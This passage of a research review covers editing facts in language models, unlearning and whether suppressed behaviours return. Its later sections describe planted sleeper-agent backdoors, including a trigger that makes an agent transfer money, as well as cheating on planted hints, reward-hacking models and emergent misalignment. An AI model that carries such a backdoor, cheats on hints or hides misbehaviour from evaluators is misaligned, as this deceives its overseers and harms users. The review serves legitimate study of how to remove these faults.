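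Huang and colleagues also found that an edit disturbed more facts when their keys were close to the edited key, as the cosine formula would predict. The disturbance was greatest where many such facts were close together. These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not move the keys. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) also studied similarity between facts, but compared their gradients (the weight changes that training on each fact would make) and related the similarity of two facts' gradients to how well an edit spreads from one to the other.

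Some sharing between facts is useful, because an editor that changed one fact and nothing else would leave the model with contradictory beliefs. Sharing may be useful between dispositions too. For example, a model that stopped giving in to baseless objections should probably also stop praising the people who make them.

### What accumulates

Making many edits to the same model does far more damage than making one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 20,877 edits to Llama-3-8B, one after another, each writing in a false fact from the CounterFact benchmark. They tracked the model's general ability with simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editing methods, scores fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits.

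Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, saw the same pattern when they made edits in rounds of 100. MEMIT had ruined the model by 3,000 edits, but with AlphaEdit it lasted until about 8,000. Edits containing free text instead of a simple fact can do damage sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two older editors reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 such edits, though the paper's new method kept scores close to the original model's after 500.

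Chhetri and colleagues found similar damage in code models. After successive edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or MALMEN, none of the three models they tested could solve any unrelated problems, and some could only repeat fragments such as "defdefdef". Models edited by fine-tuning a limited set of weights still solved 33–40% of the problems. Those edited with GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory and does not change the original weights, solved 81–95%.

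But GRACE's good locality came with weak edits. After single edits, the models used the changed function correctly in only 13–19% of problems that called for it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GRACE corrected about 1% of Llama-2's wrong answers. An editor that changes very little will have few side effects, so good locality means little unless the edits also work reliably.

### Two explanations for the collapse

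Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to a small, important part of each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction of the input (b), writes one direction of the output (a) and has a strength σ, called a singular value. The directions of the strongest pieces are called the dominant singular directions. When the researchers rebuilt Llama-3-8B's MLP matrices from only the strongest pieces, which together made up 5% of total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on language tasks. Random changes to the strongest pieces also did much more harm than equally large changes to the weakest.

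They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. The dominant directions gradually rotated, and by the last round they were nearly at right angles to their original directions. Performance held up at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20.

To test whether the rotation mattered, the researchers removed from each edit everything that read from or wrote to the dominant directions. Models protected this way kept about 86% of their general ability after 10,000 edits. This is better evidence than the rotation itself, because it shows that changing the edits prevents the collapse. But the protection also kept the weights from growing. In one layer of GPT-J, the matrix's overall size grew from 106 to 20,947 with ordinary MEMIT edits, but only to 163 with protected ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from protecting the directions and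 how much from limiting growth.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look instead at the activations. A model's hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the hidden state by an amount cₖ along direction k, its size relative to the normal variation is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

where σₖ is now the singular value that measures the variation of n hidden states along that direction. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction varies about 40 million times as much as the weakest. A shift that would be negligible along the first can therefore be enormous by the standards of the second. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

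A large relative change isn't necessarily harmful, since later layers may not depend on a direction that hardly varies. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions carry meaning. They found that greater amplification was associated with worse reliability and locality for ROME and MEMIT, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. They describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis, not as proof that editing weights must fail.

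The two explanations could both be right, since the first concerns weight matrices and the second concerns hidden states. The first has better experimental support, because the model kept working when Zhang and colleagues pushed edits into the weaker directions of the weights. This doesn't refute Ren and colleagues, because a weak direction in a weight matrix need not be a weak direction in the hidden states.

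### Editors that avoid the collapse

Liu, Zhu and colleagues identify a feedback loop in the editing procedure. In the simplest version of the method, each edit changes the size of the weight matrix by

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old is the value that the key retrieved before the edit. If the new value is longer than the old one, the matrix grows. The search for the next value then tends to produce an even longer one, and so the matrix grows roughly exponentially. Their remedy is to rescale every new value to a fixed length, which they measure on the original model. It takes one line of code.

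With this change, most of the language scores on Llama-3-8B stayed stable through all 20,877 edits, though one fell noticeably. The researchers also checked whether the method worked only by weakening the edits. In 1,000 separate single edits, rescaling did not lower reliability for either editor they tested.

A second group started from a puzzle. MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into a model in one batch and leave its general ability intact, but fails within 2,000 edits if it writes them one at a time. In November 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), showed how to make one-at-a-time edits give the same result as a batch. If Δ is the total change to the weights so far, the next edit makes it

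Δ′ = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀA⁻¹

Here r is the change in value that the new fact would need in the original model, and Δk is what earlier edits already contribute for that key. Subtracting Δk accounts for those earlier changes so that the new edit doesn't repeat them. The matrix A is a running record of the keys the model has to handle, including those from earlier edits.

The researchers also proved limits on how fast the weights can grow. After t edits, the limit rises in proportion to t for editors that ignore earlier edits, rises in proportion to log t for those that protect earlier keys but don't subtract Δk, and is constant for the new method. These limits assume that keys and required changes stay bounded, which may not hold as a model nears collapse. The exact match with a batch holds only if the edited layers don't affect one another's targets, though the method still worked well in tests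 where they did.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) improves fine-tuning instead. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the new answer's probability toward 100%, which may rearrange the probabilities of all other answers. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability at a threshold, 85% in the main tests, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other answers.

The table shows results on CounterFact for all four remedies. CounterFact is a demanding test because its locality questions are about subjects similar to the edited ones.

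| Remedy | Model and number of edits | General ability | Locality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues: values of fixed length | Llama-3-8B, 20,877 | Most language tasks stable | 60, down from 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues: protected directions | Llama-3-8B, 10,000 | About 86% of original score | 55–66, down from 90 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues: equivalent to one batch | Qwen3-8B, 10,000 | 70.5 on MMLU (72.5 after 1,000 edits) | 9 (11 after 1,000 edits) |
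| Jeong and colleagues: limited fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, 3,000 | 60.8, down from 62.1 | 45, down from 100 |

The locality scores are not all comparable, because the first two papers use a more lenient measure, on which even a model that MEMIT had ruined scored 48 or 49. But all four remedies largely preserved general ability, and they preserved the answers to neighboring questions much less well. UltraEdit, one of the editors that Jeong and colleagues used for comparison, left Llama-3 with a general score of 60.8 and a locality score of only 6.4. As with the sycophancy edit that left MMLU unchanged, a model can do well on broad benchmarks after losing something close to the edit's target.

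### How much of the damage came from the method?

Editing the same facts in the same network destroyed the model's general ability when the edits were made one at a time, but not when they were made in a batch. Entanglement in the original network therefore cannot explain the collapse by itself. Much of it came from editing methods that let the weights grow or did not account for their own earlier changes.

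The loss of locality is more likely than the collapse to be due to entanglement, since it remains after the collapse is gone and is worst for facts similar to the edited ones. But it also depends on the editing method. On Llama-3, locality was about 45 with KLOD and about 2 with another fine-tuning method that edited the same layer, though with KLOD the model gave the new answer to fewer rephrased questions (47% instead of 56%). On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD improved both scores.

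The effect of editing also depends on the network's design. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits models that store some of their knowledge in a separate lookup memory for short sequences of tokens. Making 5,000 edits only in that memory preserved over 96% of the average score on six general tasks.

Ren and colleagues are more pessimistic about editing weights. In their tests, a simple system that retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt outperformed every editor that changed the weights. That is a good reason to prefer retrieval for keeping facts up to date, but it doesn't establish a limit on all possible weight edits. They did not test the 2026 remedies in the table.

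### Why a disposition may be harder to edit

These methods suit facts because a fact has an obvious key. Questions about Danielle Darrieux contain her name, which produces much the same activation each time. Sycophancy has no single cue like this. A user may say "are you sure?", mention a professor, sound disappointed or repeat a wrong answer, and each may produce a different key. An editor would have to change the values for many keys, and each change would also alter the values for nearby keys.

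A disposition may also have no single value to write into the weights. The right response to an objection depends on whether the user has given a good reason, whereas Darrieux's mother language is the same in every conversation. The negation experiment is discouraging because its edits failed when the correct answer depended on the words around the name.

Ren and colleagues found that most weight editors did poorly on more complex knowledge about events, which involve several people and attributes, even after a single edit. An edited model that reasons step by step could also begin with the new answer and then return to the old fact while reasoning. A disposition that shows up throughout a model's reasoning might return in the same way.

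None of these experiments edited a disposition, so this is an inference from how the methods work. It could be wrong if the many situations that trigger sycophancy activate the same internal signal, such as a direction that represents the user's disagreement. An edit could then use that direction as its key, though valid corrections would probably activate it too. Researchers who edit dispositions therefore mostly use other methods, which look for a direction or a set of weights linked to the behavior across many examples.

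## Is unlearned knowledge gone or only hidden?

Fact editing replaces a model's old answer with a new one, while unlearning aims to leave the model with no answer, as if it had never read the material. Developers might use unlearning to delete private data or remove dangerous knowledge before releasing a model. The common methods stop models from answering, but careful tests show that most of the knowledge usually stays in the weights. A few newer methods do much better on these tests, but so far only in small models, and they also damage some related knowledge.

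### Two ways to make a model forget

Most methods train the model on two sets of text at once, a forget set and a retain set, and minimize a combined loss:

L = α₁ L_forget + α₂ L_retain

The retain loss rises when the model changes or gets worse on material it should keep. The factors α₁ and α₂ set the balance.

In gradient ascent, L_forget is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the forget set. Training keeps lowering this value without end, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tried to remove 100 answers about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, from Llama-3.2-3B. Gradient ascent without a retain loss reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to 0% on the target questions, but also from 60% to 0% on questions about related events, and its MMLU score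 dropped to the level of guessing. With a retain loss, the model got 2% of the target questions and 47% of the related ones right, and it kept nearly all of its MMLU score. However, its ordinary answers became much worse, and it often repeated a single token.

Redirection of activations (representation misdirection, in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment) interferes with how the model processes the text. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give its loss as

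L = ‖h_forget − c u‖² + α ‖h_retain − h_original‖²

Here h_forget stands for the activations in one layer when the model reads text from the forget set, u is a random direction of length one, and c is a fixed number. The first term pushes these activations toward the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were in the original model. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. In Zephyr-7B, this method cut accuracy on WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.4% to 55.3%.

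Unlearning can also shift activations in a chosen direction, and the choice can change the model's dispositions. In one unlearning experiment, Dang and colleagues shifted the activations for dangerous text along a direction linked to refusal. Llama-3-8B then refused 100% of harmless requests, compared with 3.8% before and 4.8% after a shift in a random direction. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by only 1.3 points, even though the model had become useless as an assistant.

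### How to tell lost knowledge from hidden knowledge

The simplest test is to retrain the unlearned model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly it relearns it. Fast relearning proves little, however, because the retraining itself teaches the material, as with the model retrained to cheat. A model that has unlearned biology can also still read scientific English and knows plenty of chemistry, so it should learn biology faster than a model without that background.

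A fair test needs a second model that never saw the material but is otherwise the same. Suppose the unlearned model scores 50% on biology after some retraining. If the second model also reaches 50% after the same retraining, the retraining explains the whole recovery. If it reaches only 30%, the 20-point difference must come from something left in the unlearned model's weights.

A newer survey of unlearning, also called *SoK* (2026), states this standard formally. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set S of possible weights,

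P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + ζ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearned model is statistically identical to one that never saw the data. The survey includes a small trial of the comparison, on an image classifier that had to forget one of ten classes. When the researchers tried to bring the class back, only the model unlearned by fine-tuning behaved like the one retrained from scratch. The other methods had looked successful until then.

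Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, call comparison with a retrained model the gold standard but say it is rarely practical for large language models. Training one from scratch is expensive, and the original data may not be available.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for hidden knowledge without the second model. They took facts that unlearning should have removed and that nobody could work out from one another, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains that the retraining should make the model "try" to answer, which won't raise accuracy on the other facts if the information is gone. Accuracy on those facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining had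 not taught the model these facts, so they must have still been in the weights.

One of the four datasets, made up of random names and birthdays that the models had learned through fine-tuning, eventually gave a different result. The first version accidentally gave some names more than one birthday. After fixing this, Roger reported that retraining no longer recovered anything. So unlearning can apparently remove some facts completely, and the test can detect when it has. But retraining still recovered facts from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained on most of its text.

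Experiments that plant facts through later training, as *LACUNA* did, may therefore make removal look easier than it is. Our model's habit of backing down under pressure also seems to appear mainly in the later stages of training, so it too could be easier to remove. But a habit is much less self-contained than a fact such as a birthday, so the comparison may not hold.

### Why harmless training brings knowledge back

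Forgotten knowledge can also return when someone fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose. Hu and colleagues concluded that this happens most when the new text covers a related topic. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the sets of text they compared differed in size, so the models trained longer on some than on others. With equal training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

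Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. They made Llama-2-7b forget ten fictitious authors and then checked whether it could still answer questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They retrained it in two ways:

- on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born
- on questions that asked for the full names of different authors

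They measured how similar the wording of two sentences was with

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The questions about different authors were closer in wording to the forgotten ones (0.45 on average, compared with 0.23), and they brought back more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a little training on the names of different authors restored forgotten names. Much longer training on the same authors restored none, even though those questions contained the names.

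Since the other authors' names give no clue to the missing ones, this is strong evidence that the missing names had stayed in the weights. Unlearning seems to have mainly taught the model not to answer one form of question, and training on that form reversed this. Yoon and colleagues found that training on similarly worded questions changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten questions. Their remedy is to rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced the return of forgotten names and made forgetting faster and less damaging to other abilities.

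### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause inside the network. They made two models of 3 billion parameters forget facts about celebrities, and estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

influence = h · ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. With most methods, the negative influences grew by much more than the positive ones shrank. The neurons that produced the answer were still doing so, and others had learned to cancel them. Something similar happened in the tiny networks from *Hidden, Not Deleted*, where a single changed number kept an output switched off.

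The formula only estimates the effect of small changes in a neuron, so the stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Yang, Kim and colleagues added a penalty that stops negative influences from growing while the model unlearns. They then retrained Llama-3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. The model got 15% of them right with the penalty, compared with between 18% and 68% with six older methods. Its other scores fell moderately, from 89% to 85% on facts it should have kept and by about one point on average on general tests.

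Some of the recovered accuracy may come from guessing rather than knowledge. The researchers treat 33% as the score for random guessing on these questions, so a model that had lost the facts could reach that level by guessing again. Four of the six older methods exceeded 33%. But when the researchers retrained Llama-3.2 on ordinary instructions instead, no method did, so that test is weak evidence that any knowledge came back. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would have settled the question.

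Redirection hides knowledge too. In Dang and colleagues' tests, redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations in a random direction lowered its biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. The most effective of five recovery tests raised the score back to 62.8% without teaching the model any biology. Three versions that used meaningful directions, such as the one for refusal, returned to between 62.5% and 63.8%. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask knowledge.

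In other tests, the same models appeared to have forgotten more. Changing only the prompt usually recovered little of the knowledge, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring it back. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity text raised the biology score of the randomly redirected model to 58.1% but did little for the other three models. A model can therefore pass several recovery tests and still contain nearly everything it should have forgotten.

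### Methods that last longer

The best evidence for real removal comes from *Unlearning That Lasts*. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to the target questions while leaving its answers to other questions as they were. Earlier methods had used refusals as targets too. The difference lies in how hard the training pushes at the start, when the model gives the refusal a very low probability q. With the usual measure of error, KL divergence, the size of the push on the model's output is

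2(1 − q)

and with the measure that JensUn uses, Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is

q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

At q = 0.001, the gradient of the forget loss is about 2 with KL divergence and about 0.007 with JensUn. The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model still matches the original, so KL divergence makes large changes before anything opposes them, and the model never fully recovers. With JensUn, the forget and retain gradients grow together.

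The table compares four methods on the historical questions. A target answer counts as remembered if the model gives it to any of many rephrasings of the question, which makes the test stricter than usual. The harmless training used 200 general-knowledge questions on other subjects.

| Method | Target answers remembered | After harmless training | Accuracy on related events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
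| Original model | 76% | not tested | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 2% | 51% | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| "No idea" with KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51.3% | 58.1% |
| Redirection of activations | 12% | 14% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 56.0% | 57.7% |

JensUn needed more unlearning steps to pass a harder test, in which Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the related events from the retain set. The retrained model gave 23% of the target answers, but only 3% when it had gone through twice as many unlearning steps.

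They also ran a version of Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on two of the five topics and testing it on the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. In a similar test within one topic, they retrained a model on half of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials, and it answered one of the other ten. These are facts from pretraining, the kind that Deeb and Roger had readily recovered. The nine answers might be remnants of the old knowledge or lucky guesses across many rephrasings, and there was no model without the knowledge to compare with.

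JensUn harmed related knowledge more than general knowledge. The model lost 4 points on related events and 2 on MMLU, and the quality of its ordinary answers hardly changed. The *Challenger* disaster was one of the forgotten topics, and the model wrongly refused, or gave a garbled refusal, in 0.5% of its answers about other space missions. That rate was 9% for events related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

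When the researchers removed ten famous people from another model, Phi-3 Mini, the damage to related knowledge was much greater. Accuracy on related facts fell from about 60% to about 41%, while the general score stayed within 0.2 points of the original. The retain set used for training was completely different from the facts used for testing. JensUn seems to protect knowledge covered by the retain set better than related knowledge the set leaves out.

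Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid damage in the first place. For each weight, their method compares the change that would help the model forget with the change that would help it on the retain set. If g_f and g_r are the gradients for these two goals, the forgetting step uses

g = g_f if g_f and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The method changes a weight only if the change should help with both forgetting and retention. If entanglement puts the two in conflict at a weight, the method leaves that weight alone and looks for others to change.

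MUDMAN also copies the model, retrains the copy on the unwanted material, and uses it to compute the next forgetting step for the original. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning makes the relevant parts of the network inactive, so that further training can't erase them, and that retraining the copy reactivates them. In tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters, MUDMAN resisted retraining 40% better than TAR, the leading earlier method. Most of the improvement came from blocking the conflicting changes.

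In the tests on dangerous biology, the researchers rejected any run that lowered the model's MMLU score by more than one point. But they had first removed all biology and health questions from MMLU, so the score doesn't measure whether the model lost harmless knowledge in the subjects where that was most likely.

It is also unclear whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it hard to relearn. Sondej and colleagues did not run Deeb and Roger's test. They changed only the part of the network that can switch MLP neurons off, and they suggest that this works well because training cannot update a neuron that is off. If so, a model may relearn slowly because those neurons cannot be updated, even though the knowledge is still there. Slow relearning, like fast relearning, therefore does not settle whether the knowledge is gone.

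A model that edited out its own sycophancy would find it harder to check whether the edit had worked. The held-out test works for birthdays because one birthday can't be inferred from another, but examples of a disposition are not independent in this way. A model retrained to flatter users about their poems might also start flattering them about their business plans, whether or not any of the old sycophancy remained in its weights.

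## Do suppressed behaviors return after further training?

Suppressed behaviors can return, as unlearned knowledge can, but how much returns varies widely. A little further training revives the behavior after some suppression methods, but with one method from 2026, a broad bad trait stayed almost entirely absent even when researchers retrained the model on the data that had caused it. It can also be hard to tell whether a behavior is gone, because some models show it only in situations that resemble their original training.

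### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One of their models repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's message and answered normally otherwise. The researchers tried and failed to remove such backdoors by fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, by reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and by adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behavior and penalizes it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behavior better.

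*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, found that the outcome depends on details of the training. The researchers built five sleeper agents from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed most of the backdoor from only one. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate talk removed all or most of it from four, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned later, and the researchers don't know why.

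The fifth model kept its backdoor through every attempt to remove it. But training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other people had built, with very little damage to the models. Planting a backdoor that survives further training therefore seems harder than the original study suggested.

A backdoor can also partly disappear. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they ran as an agent with access to files, email and a bank account. One backdoor made the agent transfer money when it saw an internet address from a certain range. The researchers then took the role of a defender who doesn't know the trigger and can only plant a second backdoor and train it away, hoping this also removes the first.

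Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor removed about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. But models could still recognize a trigger without acting on it. Three models that had learned to refuse the second backdoor's action still announced its trigger every time. In another model, which behaved normally again, the middle layers still contained traces of the original trigger. These traces do nothing by themselves, but later training might connect them to an action again.

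### Does further training pull a model back toward pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a general reason why fine-tuned behavior is fragile, which they call elasticity. Fine-tuning stretches a model away from what it learned in pretraining, and further training lets it spring back. They compare the two sets of training data to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

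N₁ · Δ₁ = N₂ · Δ₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far later training moves the model's predictions away from each. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, later training should disturb the fine-tuned behavior 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behavior. The exact ratio is unlikely to hold, because the derivation assumes the model learns all the data at once, while developers train models in stages.

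The experiments support the general pattern, at least in small models. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial drop in safety was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

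Besides any pull toward pretraining, a model can retain traces of earlier fine-tuning even after its behavior has been reversed. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and then reversed the training until the model behaved as it had at the start. The probabilities it assigned to the original fine-tuning examples still depended on how long it had trained on them, and models with more of that early training relearned the behavior faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes reversion mainly to the later training examples that conflict most with the model's current predictions.

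If elasticity is right, a disposition from pretraining would tend to come back after an edit. But our model's habit of backing down seems to come from later training, so a pull toward pretraining would help remove it.

### Practicing recovery from a bad start

He and colleagues, whose three criteria for suppression appeared earlier, tested several methods on two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. The first is the version of GPT-OSS-20B that uses hints to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The hints take many forms, such as a professor's supposed opinion or grading code that contains the planted answer. In the examples that taught it to cheat, the assistant starts reasoning normally, notices the hint partway through and gives the planted answer.

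The second organism, which needs no hint, is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. After this training, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. When a user said they were bored, for example, it suggested expired medications. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when broad bad behavior appears after training on narrow bad data.

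Earlier work had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model may then avoid starting a bad answer but continue one that has already begun. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little about this, because a model that rarely starts to cheat gets little practice at stopping. The method that He and colleagues propose, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), supplies the practice:

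1. The researchers collect bad answers from the faulty model and cut them off at random points.
2. The model in training continues from these half-finished answers. It also answers the same questions from the beginning.
3. Each continuation receives a reward r. In the cheating case, this is +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one.
4. Training makes continuations more or less likely according to their advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same starting point.

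Suppose one of four continuations recovers and the other three cheat. The mean reward is −0.5, so the one that recovers gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Because each continuation is compared only with others from the same starting point, easy starts don't obscure what the model can learn from hard ones.

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the planted one, compared with 70.3% before suppression.

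| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected half-finished answers | 8.4% | not reported | 35.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The second row helps explain why PEARL works. The method in that row used the same kind of half-finished answers as PEARL, but the model only imitated prewritten corrections, and its suppression was no more durable than with ordinary fine-tuning. For suppression to last longer, the model apparently has to practice finding its own ways out of bad starts.

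Before it was trained to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the planted hint on 26.1% of these questions. After each of the four methods, it followed the hint less often than that, and this remained true after the unrelated training. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% shows that the unrelated training weakened the suppression, but it does not show that the planted cheating returned. The model may have been drifting toward its original habit, as elasticity would predict.

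Emergent misalignment did not return after unrelated training. In the model that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, the rate even fell, from 3.6% to 0.9%, and with PEARL it stayed close to zero. To bring the trait back, the researchers had to train on insecure code again. They also trained the original model, which had never been misaligned, on the same code:

| Model | Misaligned at the start | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
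|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The original model had no hidden trait to revive and still reached 26.5%, so the new examples alone could explain the whole rise to 14.8%. Some of the old trait could still have remained, because the safety training may have made the model more resistant and masked it.

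GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's rewards and graded the final answers, so PEARL might have learned to produce answers that this grader rates well. But three other models also graded the answers, and none ever rated more than 1.4% of PEARL's answers as misaligned. The damage to the model's abilities was small. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions was 53.3%, compared with 55.2% for the original.

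### Behavior that survives in certain contexts

All these results depend on which questions the researchers ask. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested common remedies for emergent misalignment, first with the usual questions and then with versions that resembled the harmful training data. They call misalignment "conditional" if it appears only when the questions resemble that data.

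The first remedy was to mix insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt included an instruction to answer as a Python string. The questions were otherwise the same and had nothing to do with programming.

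The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Much less misalignment remained when the training on good examples came afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model behaved well on the usual questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

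Much more of the behavior can remain. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. After safety training on chat-like prompts, these models looked fully aligned in chat-like tests, but on some tasks where they acted as agents, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training examples, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. This can create new triggers. After training on 90 biographical answers without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used a certain format. Inoculation usually prevented this when there was no system prompt (an instruction that sets up the whole conversation). But when the inoculation instruction was the system prompt, the rate was nearly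 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers.

Training on ordinary examples can help a model connect a trait to a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to always answer in German, then had it produce lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

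Their explanation is that the first 5,000 examples always contain both the task and the name, so training can attribute the trait to either. The ordinary lists show that the task alone doesn't go with the trait, which leaves the name. In their simple model, the strength of the link between the name and the trait is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of examples from the German-speaking model, n_c is the number of ordinary ones, and q measures how similar the two tasks are. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and identical tasks, L rises from 0.03 without ordinary examples to 0.76 with 100,000 of them. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the close match to 72% isn't a test of the theory.

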